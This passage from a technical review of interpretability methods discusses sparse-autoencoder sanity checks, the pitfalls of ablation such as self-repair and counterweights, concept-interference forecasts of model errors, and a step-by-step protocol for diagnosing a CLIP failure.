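*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed random, or nearly random, did about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the usual tools could describe their features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the model's output by editing features. The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four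 types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known features, although they explained 71 per cent of the variance.

Neither study used CLIP, but their findings probably apply to it. An untrained image encoder also passes on information about colours and edges, so an autoencoder might find a "red" feature in it. A well-named feature and a good reconstruction are therefore weak evidence about what CLIP has learned. The editing result also suggests that an edit can work even if the dictionary hasn't found the units the model computes with.

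The practical results still have value. The skin-lesion classifier became less sensitive to redness whether or not "redness" is one of the encoder's natural units. Joseph and colleagues also compared their chosen features with random ones from the same dictionary, which supports their choice of features, though not the dictionary as a whole.

### What ablation leaves open

Removing a component is better evidence than reading from it. But the result can mislead in several ways.

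Removing a component may cause other components to make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation as the difference between the expected and actual drop in the right word's score. If an attention head adds 0.5 to that score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other components have made up 0.3. Using the 0.2 drop alone would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

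Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair occurs because some later components always partly cancel the signal, so removing the signal also removes the cancellation. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and a later one subtracts 40 per cent of that, leaving 3. Deleting the first component lowers the score by 3 instead of 5 because the subtraction disappears too, without any repair.

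They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models, by varying the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal from its normal value (1) through absent (0) to reversed (−1). The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where a negative $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 depended reliably on the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. A single deletion measures one point on the line and can't show its slope. Hufe and colleagues' experiment with written words varied the strength of attention over a range, which is one reason it is more convincing than their ablations alone.

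Gandelsman and colleagues' ablations leave the input to later layers unchanged, so those layers can't compensate for what was removed. Dyslexify's ablations do let later layers respond, so it may underestimate the effects of individual heads.

Removing one component at a time can miss redundant components. If two groups of heads each carry enough information about the background to cause CLIP's errors, removing either group alone may change little, so neither will appear to matter. Removing both would reveal their effect, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of groups.

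Removed parts may also have several functions. The heads that let a written word override the picture also help CLIP read, and those that carry gender stereotypes seem to carry gender as well. To check whether removing a property also removes other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the property's correct value after the removal and retrained its last layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

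Finally, a repair can work for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis behind it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined methods that change a fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands. Researchers had used causal tracing, which finds where restoring the original activations recovers the fact, to choose which layers to edit. The paper found that editing one layer could succeed even when tracing located the fact in another. The tracing results explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

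Some CLIP repairs improve results at least partly for reasons other than the diagnosis behind them. NegCLIP's gains come partly from detecting altered captions, and most of Locate-Then-Correct's gain in ViT-L/14 comes from strengthening the attention heads associated with birds. A good test is to apply the same repair to a part of the model that the diagnosis did not identify. If it works about as well there, the diagnosis explains little of the improvement.

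### Predicting failures in advance

All of these explanations came after somebody had noticed the failure. An explanation used to predict where the model will fail next is harder to adjust afterwards to fit the facts.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, made such forecasts for language models, and a November post on the Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* summarises the work. Their idea is that two concepts interfere when the model represents them in similar directions. They estimate directions $a_i$ from examples of each concept alone, then score a combination by

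$$\mathrm{CI}=\max_i\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\ne i}\lvert\cos(a_i,a_j)\rvert,$$

where $S$ is the set of directions involved. For two concepts, a cosine of 0.6 gives a score of 0.3, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.05. The method predicts more errors on the first pair without running the model on any question that combines the two.

One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. It included only questions whose two steps the model could answer separately. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell steadily as interference rose. The correlation was −0.855 across groups of questions with similar scores, but this grouping makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. The method also predicted which facts the model would fail to recall in other languages. It beat a simple baseline in every language for the Llama model, but not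 in Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B.

The forecasts still require some testing, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the examples to choose which layer to read. Interference may also accompany errors without causing them. The team did not change the angles in a trained model to see whether the errors changed.

The closest work on CLIP compares whole models. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) trained linear probes to recognise properties such as shape, size and colour, using 10 per cent of the possible combinations, then tested them on unseen combinations. Models whose embeddings were closer to a sum of one vector per property did better. This held for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, and an untrained CLIP came last. The result does not show whether the models bind each property to the right object.

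*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) predicts average accuracy across 38 CLIP models from two measures: how evenly the image embeddings are spread out and how close matching images and captions are. Neither study predicts which images or captions a given model will get wrong. FailSAE flags individual errors, but only after it has processed the image.

A CLIP version of the search looks feasible. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found that swapping one object for another in an embedding works much less often when the scene's objects share a colour or shape, which may be a form of interference. A researcher could take object vectors from pictures of single objects and rank all pairs by cosine similarity before rendering the two-object scenes. They would have to predict the errors of a probe or LABCLIP, because unmodified CLIP is near chance on almost every pair.

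### A protocol for a new failure

Suppose a researcher finds that a CLIP model often mistakes glass objects for plastic ones and wants to know why.

1. Write down the claim before testing it, for example that the image embedding records the material but the captions don't pick it up. Note which results would count against it.
2. Collect images in which material varies independently of shape, colour and background. Keep every picture of the same object or from the same photographer on one side of the split between training and test data.
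3. Train a linear probe, choose its settings on validation data, and compare it with CLIP's captions on the same test images. Report the margin of error.
4. Add controls that fit the claim. Shuffle the labels among objects of the same shape to test for a shortcut. To claim that CLIP learned the property, run the same probe on at least 20 encoders with random weights.
5. If the probe fails, try the patch tokens and a small nonlinear probe before concluding that the information is missing. Check that the same set-up can detect a property that the embedding is known to contain.
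6. Intervene at several strengths and in both directions. Compare the effect with that of at least 20 random heads or directions of the same size, and correct for the number of components tested.
7. Measure what else the intervention changes, including ordinary accuracy and tasks that need the removed information.
8. Choose the repair on one dataset and test it once on another with a different source of images. Include the same repair in a random place and a simple alternative, such as better captions.
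9. Use the diagnosis to rank objects that nobody has tested, publish the ranking, and then photograph them.
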